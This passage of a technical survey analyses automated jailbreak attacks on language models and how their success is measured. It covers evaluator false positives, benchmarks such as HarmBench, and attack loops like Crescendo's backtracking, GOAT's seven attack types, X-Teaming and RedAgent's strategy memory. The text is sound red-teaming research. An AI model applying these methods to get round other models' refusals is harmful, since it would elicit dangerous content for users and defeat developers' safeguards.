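$$r = p(1-m) + (1-p)f$$

With $f=0.12$ and $m=0.15$, the two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of 44%, but a true rate of 10% would appear as 19%, and a true rate of 90% as 78%. The measured rate is within 2.5 points of the true rate only when the true rate is between about 35% and 54%.

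### False successes over many attempts

A loop counts an objective as achieved if the evaluator accepts any one of its attempts. Suppose that every attempt really fails, and that the evaluator wrongly accepts each one with probability $f$, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If an evaluator wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is about 10% in ten attempts, 45% in sixty and 60% in PAIR's ninety. It is 97% in the 340 queries that TAP can make. A test of 100 objectives with ninety attempts each would report about 60 successes even if every attack failed.

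Attempts at the same objective are not independent, though. Their wording is often similar, and an evaluator that misclassifies one reply will probably misclassify similar ones. Suppose it wrongly marks 10% of replies as successes for one in ten objectives, and makes no errors on the rest. The average false positive rate is still 1%, but after ninety attempts per objective, only about 10% of objectives have a false success, rather than the 60% expected if every attempt had an independent 1% chance of one.

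The false positive rate also varies with the type of reply. A plain refusal is easier to classify correctly than a long reply that plays along with a story but leaves out the dangerous part. None of PAIR's attacks on Claude 2.1 succeeded, so it used all ninety queries on each of 100 behaviours, and Llama Guard classed all 9,000 replies as safe. At the measured false positive rate of 7%, about 630 should have been wrongly classed as jailbreaks. Claude 2.1 probably just refused, whereas the set used to measure the 7% presumably contained many borderline replies. False positives are therefore most likely with targets that partly comply, and the rate may rise during a search as the attacker moves the target away from plain refusals.

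Scoring the same reply repeatedly has a similar effect. GPT-4's verdicts varied between calls, so in the transfer tests Mehrotra and colleagues asked for each verdict ten times and counted a success if any of the ten was positive. A majority vote would have reduced the random errors, but under their rule a single false positive was enough to count as a success. The transfer rates for both TAP and PAIR may therefore be too high.

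### The benchmarks of 2024

By early 2024, researchers had tested their attacks in so many ways that the published scores were hard to compare. *HarmBench* counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in the papers it surveyed, which rarely compared the same methods. It supplies 510 behaviours, 110 of which involve an image. It sets aside 100 for development and 410 for the final test, and its rules forbid tuning attacks or defences on the test behaviours. Some behaviours come with background material, such as a profile of an invented person, that makes the requested answer almost impossible to find with a search engine.

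Papers had no standard limit on the length of the target's reply. With keyword matching, changing this limit can change the success rate by up to 30%. A short limit can cut off a reply before it reaches a warning that contains a listed refusal phrase, so the reply counts as a success. *HarmBench* sets the limit at 512 tokens, while PAIR and TAP had used 150.

The benchmark also tests candidate evaluators on three unusual kinds of reply: ones that begin with a refusal and then comply, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful text about a different behaviour. Many commonly used evaluators failed these tests. To detect copyrighted text, the benchmark compares hashes, which are short codes computed from passages, instead of asking a language model to judge.

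The first *HarmBench* experiments covered 18 attacks and 33 models and defences. No attack worked well on every target, and no defence worked well against every attack. Robustness did not depend on model size, whereas Ganguli and colleagues had found that it did in models trained with human feedback. *HarmBench* defines the success rate as the share of test prompts that elicit the behaviour, so its rates aren't directly comparable with PAIR's, which are the share of objectives achieved in up to ninety attempts.

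*JailbreakBench* is designed to make results repeatable. It has 100 harmful behaviours, about half of them new, in ten categories, and pairs each behaviour with a harmless request on the same topic. A tester can use the harmless requests to detect a defence that blocks attacks only because it refuses nearly everything. The benchmark standardises the system prompts, the chat format and the scoring, but not the attacks, which may need to adapt to each defence.

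Its archive stores the prompts, replies, verdicts and query counts behind submitted results. Many earlier papers withheld their prompts, so nobody could check their successes. A researcher with a better evaluator can now rescore an old experiment from the stored replies without rerunning the attack.

According to *JailbreakBench*, StrongREJECT (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues that existing evaluators are inadequate and proposes more detailed criteria for a valid jailbreak.

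### One attack with several scores

PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 is 48% in the revised version of its own paper and 60% in the TAP paper. The target, objectives, attacker, evaluator and query limit all differ between the two experiments.

| Experiment | Target | Objectives | Attacker | Evaluator | Query limit | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues, 2023 version | GPT-4, a 2023 version | 50 from AdvBench | Vicuna-13B | GPT-4 | 60 | 62% |
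| Mehrotra and colleagues | GPT-4, June 2023 | the same 50 | Vicuna-13B | GPT-4 | 60 | 60% |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | the same 50 | Vicuna-13B | GPT-4 | 60 | 44% |
| Chao and colleagues, revised version | GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | 100 from *JailbreakBench* | Mixtral | Llama Guard | 90 | 48% |

In the revised PAIR paper, "GPT-4" means the January 2024 preview, which the paper calls GPT-4 Turbo when it serves as an evaluator. The two experiments with nearly the same settings gave 62% and 60%, so PAIR's results seem fairly repeatable. Mehrotra and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to the attacker's randomness and changes in the commercial models over time.

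In the human grading described earlier, PAIR had similar success rates against GPT-4 (60%) and GPT-4 Turbo (58%), but in the first three rows its rate is 16 points lower against GPT-4 Turbo. Nearly all of that gap came from the evaluator, which must have rejected at least seven GPT-4 Turbo replies that people accepted. The standards differed slightly, since GPT-4, as the evaluator, had to award a 10 for a complete answer, while the human graders followed guidelines from earlier research.

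These human counts also conflict with the error rates that Mehrotra and colleagues report for GPT-4 as an evaluator, which are 13% false positives and no false negatives. If GPT-4 had no false negatives, people could never count more successes than it did, but they counted more in three cases: PAIR on GPT-4 Turbo, PAIR on GPT-3.5 (68% by human count against 56% by GPT-4) and TAP on GPT-3.5 (80% against 76%). The reported error rates may come from a smaller sample of replies.

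On GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4 also erred in opposite directions for the two attacks. It counted four more successes than people did for TAP and seven fewer for PAIR, which explains why TAP's lead was so much wider in GPT-4's count. On PaLM-2, it overcounted both, giving TAP 98% and PAIR 86%, compared with 70% and 62% when people judged the responses. These results show that researchers can't assume an evaluator has the same bias towards every method, which would at least let it rank them correctly.

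### ADVERSA's panel of three

In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) used a panel of three models to score responses and recorded how often they disagreed. A version of Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned to write attacks, held conversations of up to ten rounds with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. It pursued each of five objectives once with each target, for 15 conversations in all. The same three commercial models graded every reply from 1 (a firm refusal) to 5 (a complete and usable answer). A conversation counted as a jailbreak when the median grade reached 4, meaning that at least two of the three evaluators gave a 4 or higher.

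The attacker saw only the target's replies, not the panel's grades, so it could not learn to tailor its attacks to the panel, which still decided when to stop.

Four of the 15 conversations (26.7%) ended in a jailbreak. In three of these, all three evaluators gave the first reply a 5. The fourth succeeded in its second round, with grades of 4, 5 and 4. Evaluators mostly disagreed over whether to give a 1 or a 2, which depends on whether a refusal that acknowledges the topic counts as firm. These disagreements do not affect the jailbreak count. With only 15 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is roughly 8% to 55%.

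Owiredu-Ashley argues that in several rounds the median prevented false positives and false negatives that a single evaluator would have produced. However, the experiment had no human labels, so it can't show whether the majority or the outlier was right. The panel's members were also the targets, and a third of the grades came from a model assessing its own reply. Each evaluator received only the latest reply, so the panel could miss harmful information that a target had given out in pieces over several rounds.

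The attacker introduced errors that no panel could correct. It refused to write an attack in three rounds against Gemini, which made Gemini look more resistant than it was. In earlier trials with longer conversations, it gradually dropped its objective after about 15 turns and began thanking the target for its insights.

### Audits on the replies that attacks produce

Agreement within a panel can be very high. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models comply with requests that break the norms of research integrity, used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as evaluators. They agreed on 96.3% of the 20,548 replies for which both gave a valid verdict. Claude gave no valid verdict on 979 of the 21,600 replies, and leaving these out would raise the agreement rate if they were unusually difficult. Three people also labelled about 1,000 replies, 200 for each of five ways of framing the request. Agreement,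 both among the people and between the people and the models, was lowest for covert prompts, which disguise the request as many successful attacks do.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the largest of these audits, and its results are much worse. The researchers ran five attacks, including PAIR and GCG, on four open models, using 100 *HarmBench* behaviours. StrongREJECT's classifier flagged replies as harmful, and people then rated 6,642 of these from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful. Four other evaluators graded the same replies. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, their average accuracy was only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The *HarmBench* classifier was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to direct requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's.

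Moving the threshold between harmful and harmless did not help. An evaluator called JailJudge scored a random harmful reply from Llama 3.1 8B above a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Guessing would give 50%.

People labelled only the replies that StrongREJECT's classifier had already flagged, which removed most of the ordinary refusals that are easy to classify. The classifier had wrongly flagged the harmless replies that remained, and other evaluators were likely to make the same mistake. These figures therefore don't show that evaluators perform at chance on all replies. The audit measures how well a second evaluator can correct the first one's false positives, and it provides little evidence about false negatives.

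The paper is also inconsistent about how many mistakes the first evaluator made. It counts 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless replies, but says the harmful ones were 78% of the total. It also says that higher harm scores were rarer, which supports the counts. If the counts are right, people judged almost four in five of the flagged replies to be harmless.

The Best-of-N attack benefited most from such errors. It sends the same request up to 10,000 times with random changes to individual characters, and it succeeds if the evaluator accepts a single reply as harmful. To correct for false positives, the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the evaluator's precision, the share of accepted replies that were actually harmful. For example, a reported rate of 90% with a precision of 30% becomes 27%, which is lower than the 42% produced by a reported rate of 60% with a precision of 70%.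 In one of the paper's comparisons, this correction moved Best-of-N from first place to last.

Adding evaluators did not solve the problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measures their agreement on a reply by

$$1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

where $q$ is the share of evaluators that class it as harmful, and a term with $q=0$ or $1-q=0$ counts as zero. With four evaluators, the score is 1 if all agree, about 0.19 if three do, and 0 if they split evenly. For several behaviours the average was close to 1 while the evaluators were consistently wrong. *SciIntBench*'s 96.3% therefore can't show by itself that its two evaluators were right, though they were newer models doing a different task.

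Some disagreements come from how success is defined. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the target tried to comply, even when its instructions would not work. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared an evaluator with human labels and found that it classed many refusals as compliance, but rarely the reverse. After the first round of labelling, the researchers added a rule that a reply is a refusal if it keeps the request's framing but omits its content, as when a story has the requested characters but none of the requested instructions. If people need a written rule for such replies, an evaluator without one will probably judge them inconsistently. Even superficial changes to the text can affect an evaluator's judgement. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a software library for testing evaluators, found none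 that was robust in every test when the researchers changed the formatting or paraphrased the text.

One remedy is to keep only the behaviours that evaluators score more accurately. *A Coin Flip for Safety* selects 41 of its behaviours this way, which raises average accuracy to 70%. This makes scores more reliable but tends to remove subtle harms, so a model's weaknesses there would go unmeasured.

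The same paper also recommends collecting several accepted replies for each behaviour instead of stopping at the first. If 25% of accepted replies are real jailbreaks and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is real rises from 25% with one accepted reply to 76% with five. If the evaluator consistently misreads a behaviour, collecting more replies doesn't help, and a person has to read at least one.

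## Attackers that hold a conversation with the target (2024 to 2025)

PAIR and TAP start a new conversation for every prompt, so the target has no memory of earlier attempts. Most people use a chatbot differently. They ask something, read the answer and follow it up, and by the fifth message the model has four earlier exchanges in its context. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a test bench for conversational attacks, write the target's reply at turn $t$ as

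$$r_t = \mathcal{M}(q_t \mid H_{t-1})$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the target, $q_t$ is the attacker's latest message and $H_{t-1}$ is the list of all earlier messages and replies.

A multi-turn attacker searches over whole dialogues, so no single message has to contain the forbidden request. In the shop example, it could ask how staff discounts work, then what the codes look like, and only then for a code. A filter that read each message separately would find little wrong with the first two. But a refusal also stays in the conversation history, and how much it hurts the attack depends on the target. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined five-turn attacks in which the target refused during the first two turns. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could still recover, while those on GPT-OSS-20B rarely did.

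A turn is one message and its reply in the target's conversation, which is different from a round of the loop. Three rounds of PAIR produce three one-turn conversations, whereas three rounds of a conversational attack normally produce one three-turn conversation. If the program deletes a message that the target refused, that round still uses a query but does not lengthen the conversation.

### Crescendo: gradual escalation

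*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, an attack developed at Microsoft. The attacker opens with a harmless question related to the objective. In each later message, it asks for a little more and refers to what the target has just written, so it seldom has to state the forbidden content itself. The method relies on language models' tendency to continue patterns and give weight to recent text, especially their own.

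The researchers first did this by hand and then automated it, with GPT-4 as both attacker and evaluator. A round goes as follows:

1. The attacker receives the objective, the target's last reply, and a log of earlier questions, summaries and scores. It summarizes the reply and writes the next message.
2. The target answers, with the conversation so far in its context.
3. A refusal check looks for a refusal or a triggered content filter. If it finds one, the program deletes the message from the target's history and returns to step 1. The attacker's own log keeps the refused message.
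4. Otherwise the reply stays in the conversation, and the evaluator gives a verdict, a percentage and an explanation.
5. A second evaluator checks the explanation and can reverse the verdict. GPT-4 sometimes acknowledged that a reply completed the task but wouldn't call it a success, because the content broke its safety rules.

The deletion in step 3 is called backtracking. It lets the attacker use what it saw in a refusal without leaving that refusal in the target's context. Backtracking requires some control over the conversation history, which an API gives and some chat websites don't. A run lasts ten rounds. In the published pseudocode, a refused message uses up a round, so a run with four refusals leaves a conversation of six turns. Other users choose other limits. *PsychoPass* (2026), for example, runs the version in PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming toolkit, with eight turns and two backtracks.

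Russinovich and colleagues tested whether the early turns matter, using a three-question conversation that led Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. They estimated the chance of success as the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure". For the last question, this probability was 99.9% after both earlier questions and 17.3% without the first. The last question referred to the swear word without naming it. When the question named the word, the probability was below 1%, even after both earlier questions. This is one mild example on one model, and the first word of a reply is only a rough guide to the rest.

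The main comparison used the 50 AdvBench requests from the PAIR experiments, with ten runs of each attack per request.

| Attack | GPT-4, share of runs that succeeded | GPT-4, requests with a success in ten runs | Gemini Pro, share of runs | Gemini Pro, requests with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot jailbreak | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
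| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |

A many-shot jailbreak is one long prompt full of examples of a model complying with harmful requests. The Contextual Interaction Attack leads up to its request over several turns, as Crescendo does, but uses questions that were all written in advance. Its lower scores suggest that an attacker does better by reading the target's replies.

The paper gives Crescendo's advantage on GPT-4 as 29% to 61%, calculated by dividing the gap in success rates by Crescendo's own rate. For single runs, the gap over PAIR is 16 percentage points. All the methods in the table had ten runs, but a run of PAIR and a run of Crescendo may use different numbers of queries, so the table can't show which is more successful for a fixed number of queries.

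### GOAT: seven methods and a choice at every turn

Crescendo always escalates gradually. Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, a system from Meta, let the attacker choose its approach as the conversation went on. The attacker is a general-purpose model that Meta had trained to be helpful regardless of safety, with no special training in red teaming. Its system prompt describes seven attack types:

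- Response priming dictates how the reply should begin, and refusal suppression forbids the usual refusal phrases.
- Topic splitting hides the request among unrelated tasks. Dual response asks for a safe and an unsafe answer together, and opposite intent asks for a safe answer first and then its reverse.
- Hypotheticals put the request in an invented situation, and persona modification has the target play a character.

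At each turn the attacker writes an observation about the last reply, a thought about progress towards the objective, a strategy that picks one or more of the seven methods, and the next message. The target receives only the message. This extends the written improvement in PAIR by adding a menu of methods. No evaluator runs during the conversation, so GOAT makes about a third as many model calls per turn as Crescendo, by Pavlova and colleagues' count. However, nothing detects success during the conversation either, so one that has already succeeded continues to its limit.

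The experiment used the 100 *JailbreakBench* behaviours and five targets, all now obsolete: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Conversations had at most five turns, because longer ones might not have fitted into Llama 2's context window. GOAT held ten conversations per behaviour, and succeeded if Llama 3 70B, which judged every reply, rated any of them unsafe. It succeeded on 97% of behaviours against Llama 3.1 8B, 88% against GPT-4 Turbo and 85% against Llama 2 7B.

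Pavlova and colleagues also ran Crescendo with the same attacker model and at most five requests per conversation. GOAT did better than Crescendo on every target, whether they were allowed one conversation or ten. The five-request limit favoured GOAT, since Crescendo escalates slowly and had ten rounds in its own tests. In successful conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, GOAT mostly opened with a hypothetical and used a wider mix of methods by the last turn.

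### Counting attempts, turns and queries

GOAT's published rates are values of ASR@10. ASR@$k$ is the share of objectives with at least one success in $k$ attempts, and an attempt here is a whole conversation. If $p$ is the chance that one conversation succeeds on a given objective, ASR@1 is the average of $p$ over all objectives, and ASR@10 is the average of

$$1-(1-p)^{10}$$

An ASR@10 of 88% is compatible with very different success rates for a single conversation. If all behaviours were equally difficult, a success rate of 19% per conversation would produce it. If attacks always succeeded on 88 of 100 behaviours and never on the other 12, ASR@1 would also be 88%. A casual attacker would usually fail against the first target and usually succeed against the second.

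Ten conversations of five turns each count as ten attempts but use fifty queries to the target, enough for fifty attempts by a single-prompt attacker. If each conversation has a 20% chance of success, the probability that at least one of the ten succeeds is $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%. Fifty separate prompts reach the same 89% if each has a 4.4% chance of success. A table of success per attempt would show 20% for the conversations and 4.4% for the single prompts, although both methods are equally likely to succeed at least once in fifty queries.

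Conversations also use more input tokens per query, because the target processes the whole history again at every turn. If each message has 100 tokens and each reply has 400, the inputs in a five-turn conversation have 100, 600, 1,100, 1,600 and 2,100 tokens, or 5,500 in all. Ten such conversations use 55,000 input tokens, compared with 5,000 for fifty separate prompts. The target writes 20,000 tokens in either case.

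The evaluator must also judge fifty replies, and it could wrongly mark any of them as a success. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) argues that counting a success at any of $N$ turns gives the attacker $N$ chances, so the result should be compared with a single-prompt attacker's ASR@$N$. The paper instead scores only the final reply, so that all attackers are measured by ASR@1. This rule is strict because it ignores harmful replies from earlier turns.

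### X-Teaming: a planner, a writer and a verifier

*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the attacker's work among several models. For each objective, a planner (GPT-4o) prepares different plans, each with a persona, a setting, an approach and an outline of the turns. A writer (Qwen-2.5-32B) turns a plan into messages and adapts them to the target's replies. A verifier (also GPT-4o) grades each reply from 1 to 5.

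The attack succeeds and ends if the grade reaches 5. Otherwise, if the grade holds steady or rises, the conversation moves to the next stage of the plan. If the grade falls, a fourth component uses TextGrad to rewrite the last message up to four times. TextGrad uses a model's written criticism in place of the gradient used in numerical optimization. If the plan runs out before the turn limit, the planner extends it.

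In its standard setting of ten plans with up to seven turns each, X-Teaming succeeded on 94.3% of behaviours in the *HarmBench* test set against GPT-4o, 87.4% against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 98.1% against DeepSeek V3. It succeeded on 67.9% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a larger setting of fifty plans, ten turns and five rewrites. Counting every version of each message, the first setting allows at most 350 queries per objective and the second 3,000. Most attacks used far fewer, and successful conversations took about four turns. GPT-4o's verdicts were used both to guide the search and to count successes, and they agreed with those of the *HarmBench* classifier 84.5% of the time.

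Rahman and colleagues varied the number of conversation turns used against a version of Llama 3 8B trained to resist conversational attacks. With ten plans and no rewriting, success rose from 19.5% at two turns to 92.7% at eight, then fell to 87.8% at ten. They suggest that success fell because very long conversations dilute the context. But the percentages are all multiples of 1/41, so the test apparently had 41 behaviours, and the fall amounts to two of them. The rise is far too large to be chance, but the query limit also rose, from 20 at two turns to 80 at eight. A fair comparison would have given the two-turn attack forty plans, so that both had a limit of 80 queries.

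Much of X-Teaming's advantage over Crescendo disappeared when Zhang and colleagues limited both to ten interactions with the target. X-Teaming's success rate fell by 16 to 31 points from its original settings, depending on the target, while Crescendo's changed by five points or less. Zhang and colleagues then counted only the successes that three different evaluators all accepted. Crescendo led by 67.3% to 59.8% on GPT-4o and also led on two Llama 3 models, but X-Teaming led by 25.2% to 18.3% on GPT-5.

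They also swapped parts between the methods. How the attacker writes its messages made the most difference, and Crescendo's approach was the best of the five they tested. Crescendo's single fixed strategy, sampled repeatedly, eventually did about as well as X-Teaming's pool of prepared plans, which casts some doubt on the value of X-Teaming's planner but not on the rest of its system. A combination of Crescendo's writer with X-Teaming's rewriting and conversation control beat both original methods on 19 of 21 targets.

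Newer models vary widely in how well they resist X-Teaming. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) reports that in five-turn tests, X-Teaming succeeded on 80.5% of *HarmBench* behaviours with Llama 3.3 70B, 46.5% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 13.8% with GPT-5.6 Luna.

### Whether conversation itself adds power

Papers on conversational attacks often report a large gain over single prompts. *AutoAdv* (2025), for instance, reports success rates of 86% in five turns and 35% in one, and attributes the difference to adaptation and to gradually weakening the target's defences. But a good part of the gain could come from having five chances. Five independent single prompts, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time, or somewhat less often in practice because objectives differ in difficulty.

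A clean test would run the same attacker model twice on each objective, once with fifty queries spread over ten conversations and once with fifty separate prompts, and use the same evaluator for both. No published comparison seems to have done exactly this. The closest is by He and colleagues, which limits PAIR to five queries and the conversational methods to five turns. The table averages their results over three sets of harmful requests.

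| Attack | Form | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS-20B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | single prompts | 30% | 26% | 4% | 20% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | single prompts | 71% | 47% | 4% | 41% |
| Crescendo | conversation | 56% | 22% | 8% | 29% |
| X-Teaming | conversation | 44% | 36% | 35% | 38% |

A single-prompt attack worked best on the two older models. On GPT-OSS-20B, both single-prompt attacks nearly always failed, while X-Teaming succeeded about a third of the time. Conversation may therefore matter most against targets that reliably recognize a harmful request made in a single prompt. The comparison is seriously flawed, though, because X-Teaming used GPT-4o as its attacker and PAIR used the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B. AutoDAN-Turbo also reuses strategies saved from earlier attacks.

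*David vs. Goliath* (2026) used the same method to train two attackers against tool-using agents, one limited to a single message and one allowed up to three turns. The best success rates on the hardest tasks were 73.1% with a single message and 77.4% with up to three turns. The single-message attacker had a larger token budget, but its prompts ended up only about 70 tokens long.

Another approach is to keep the content fixed and change only its form. *Jigsaw Puzzles* (2024) splits a harmful question into fragments and sends them over several turns, all in one message, or as an imitation conversation written inside one message. Using several turns worked best on almost every model, but the single message still worked fairly well, and the imitation conversation fell in between. This is reasonable evidence that the form has some effect of its own, at least for this attack.

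The effect may also be confined to particular techniques. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether payment agents would make forbidden transfers. Attacks with forged receipts worked in 112 of 2,183 multi-turn cases and 1 of 2,184 single-turn cases. The difference was negligible in the other categories, so an overall ratio would have mostly reflected the forged-receipt attacks.

Successful attacks often still work when some of their turns are removed. In one experiment, He and colleagues deleted one earlier turn at a time and had the target answer the final message again. The attack still worked after 52.9% of the deletions. Wei and colleagues replayed only the last few messages of successful attacks in a new conversation. For 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming, about half the messages were enough on average to reach the same score. The attacker may still have needed the removed turns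 to work out what to ask later, so these results don't show that it could have started with the shorter conversation.

The extra history can even hinder the attack. Wei and colleagues gave X-Teaming attacks that had failed after five turns another five turns, on six targets. Continuing from the full conversation raised the success rate by 8.8 points on average. Returning to the highest-scoring turn and replaying only the messages needed to reach that score again raised the success rate by 17.4 points, but finding those messages took extra queries.

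## RedAgent and attackers that store and reuse strategies (2024 to 2026)

PAIR, TAP and Crescendo start each objective with an empty history, so they can waste queries finding the same weakness again. For example, if PAIR finds on the third of 100 objectives that the target complies whenever a request looks like part of a safety audit, it may spend another dozen queries rediscovering this on the fourth. GAP, the graph-based version of TAP, shows the attacker the best earlier attempts but does not explain why they worked. From mid-2024, several systems kept a strategy library, a store of attack approaches that the attacker can use on every later objective.

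### RedAgent's loop and its Skill Memory

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RedAgent*, a system from Zhejiang University, divided the attacker's work among several language models. GPT-3.5 served as the planner and the attacker, and GPT-4 Turbo as the evaluator. A run goes as follows:

1. Profile the target. The program asks the target what it is and what it can do, and continues until it has a description of the target's purpose and tools. It then writes an objective to match, such as harmful code for a programming assistant.
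2. Plan. The planner reads the stored experience and chooses a strategy, a role for the attacker to play and an example to imitate.
3. Attack. The attacker turns the plan into a prompt, which the target receives in a new conversation.
4. Reflect. The evaluator grades the reply from 1 (no violation) to 5 (full compliance). It also writes an analysis of what the target was trying to do, how certain it seemed and which safeguard got in the way.
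5. Update the memory with the result and the analysis.
6. Choose the next action. The planner can bring a drifting attack back to its objective, change the strategy, reword the prompt or stop. It can also resend the same prompt, which makes sense if the strategy has worked before and the refusal may have been bad luck.

The store, called the Skill Memory, has two parts. The long-term part starts with descriptions of known strategies. Xu and colleagues collected 45 types, including fixed templates and persuasion techniques, from research papers and online jailbreak prompts, and had GPT-4 summarize them. The program adds each successful attack to this part, tagged with its objective category, question, prompt, strategy and score. The short-term part holds the scores and analyses of the last few attempts at the current objective.

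In the shop example, the profile would describe a customer-service chatbot that helps with orders and discount codes. After getting the staff code by posing as an employee whose code didn't work, the attacker would store that strategy in long-term memory under a tag such as "confidential information". If the next objective were to get the shop's supplier prices, the planner could start with the same pose.

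### RedAgent's results on chat models

The first experiment used 50 fixed objectives, so the program did not write its own. Every method used GPT-3.5 as the attacker and the same evaluator, and people then checked the results by hand. PAP, one of the baselines, rewords requests using a catalogue of persuasion techniques. The table gives the share of objectives achieved and, in brackets, the average number of queries.

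| Target | PAIR | TAP | PAP | GPTFuzzer | RedAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 94% (6.7) | 90% (4.6) | 94% (4.2) | 100% (1.2) | 100% (2.7) |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 46% (19.7) | 48% (13.3) | 58% (13.9) | 62% (17.3) | 92% (6.9) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64% (13.3) | 36% (9.7) | 58% (9.1) | 50% (15.0) | 96% (5.7) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% (9.7) | 62% (9.4) | 92% (5.6) | 12% (9.2) | 100% (3.8) |
| Gemini Pro | 94% (7.8) | 86% (6.2) | 96% (2.1) | 98% (2.3) | 100% (3.8) |
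| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% (17.1) | 22% (13.0) | 16% (11.8) | 0% | 74% (9.5) |

All of these targets are now obsolete. RedAgent had the highest success rate on every target except Vicuna, where GPTFuzzer tied with it. Xu and colleagues say that RedAgent needs fewer than five queries on average and is twice as efficient as earlier methods. The mean of its six average query counts is 5.4, compared with 7.8 for PAP and 12.4 for PAIR, so it is twice as efficient as PAIR but not PAP.

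These averages must leave out failed attacks, as those in the PAIR paper do. At the stated limit of 40 queries, PAIR's failures alone would have brought its average on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 25. RedAgent compares better when failures are counted, with about 24 queries per success on that model against about 82 for PAIR. These figures are uncertain because the RedAgent paper gives the limit as 60 in one place and 40 in another.

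The objectives may also have been easier, or the standard of success more lenient. PAIR achieved 46% on Llama-2-7B-Chat here, compared with 10% in Chao and colleagues' 2023 experiment. The objectives cover 14 categories from OpenAI's usage policies, including legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying, and a model may well be more likely to answer these requests than requests for weapons.

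### Custom applications

The profiling step matters more for applications, which developers build by giving a chat model special instructions, data or tools. Xu and colleagues tested RedAgent on 60 popular GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT published on OpenAI's marketplace, and it found a successful attack on every one. The average number of queries it needed ranged from 1.2 for programming assistants to 2.6 for productivity tools, compared with 3.8 for GPT-4 Turbo, the underlying model.

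Xu and colleagues conclude that applications with external data or tools are more vulnerable than the models they are built on. But RedAgent wrote the objectives for the GPTs itself, to suit what each one was good at, while GPT-4 Turbo faced a fixed list. Either the objectives or the targets could therefore explain the difference in the number of queries. The paper also reports no baselines for the GPTs, and success rates of 100% left little room to show an advantage over them.

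In one example that did hold the objective constant, a GPT made for mathematics refused a general jailbreak prompt but complied when the attacker presented the same request as a mathematical task. This supports the idea that an attack should fit its target's job, though one case isn't enough to tell how often that matters. A fair test would give every method the same objectives for each GPT and run RedAgent with and without its profile.

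### How much the Skill Memory contributes

Xu and colleagues varied the number of entries that the long-term memory could hold, with GPT-3.5 as the target.

| Maximum number of entries | 0 | 1 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 60% | 52% | 76% | 92% | 72% |
| Average queries | 6.1 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

With no entries in its memory, RedAgent did about as well as PAIR (64%) and PAP (58%) on the same model. Its planner, evaluator analyses and wider choice of actions therefore seem to have added little without the memory, at least on this target.

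Storing more entries did not always help. The planner receives every entry as text, and Xu and colleagues think that 50 entries were more than it could use. If so, the memory needs a better way to select entries, and they suggest retrieving only the relevant ones. The best size probably depends on the planner model. They may also have picked 25 after seeing these results, which would make the 92% a slight overestimate.

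Removing the category and question tags left the success rate at 92% but raised the average number of queries from 4.7 to 9.0, presumably because the planner took longer to find a relevant precedent.

### AutoDAN-Turbo: strategies extracted from score gains

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (October 2024) starts with an empty strategy library, whereas RedAgent's started with strategies that people had already described. It defines a strategy as any text that raises the score when added to a prompt, so a program can find strategies by comparing attempts, without anyone deciding beforehand what a strategy looks like.

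In a warm-up stage, the attacker makes repeated attempts at 50 requests, using any approach, and the program logs every prompt, reply and score. The program then draws pairs of attempts from the log. When one scored higher than the other, a summarizer model compares the two prompts and writes a name and a short definition for what the better one did differently. The program also gives the summarizer the existing names and definitions and instructs it not to duplicate them.

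The program files each strategy under the target's reply to the weaker prompt, because a strategy that overcame one refusal may well overcome a similar one. It stores this reply as an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. During later attacks, it goes through these steps after every reply:

1. Embed the latest reply and find the $2k$ stored replies closest to it.
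2. Of the strategies filed under those, keep the $k$ with the largest score gains.
3. If the largest gain is above 5, tell the attacker to use that strategy. If it is between 2 and 5, offer all the strategies in that range and let the attacker combine them. If it is below 2, tell the attacker that these strategies work poorly and that it should try something else.

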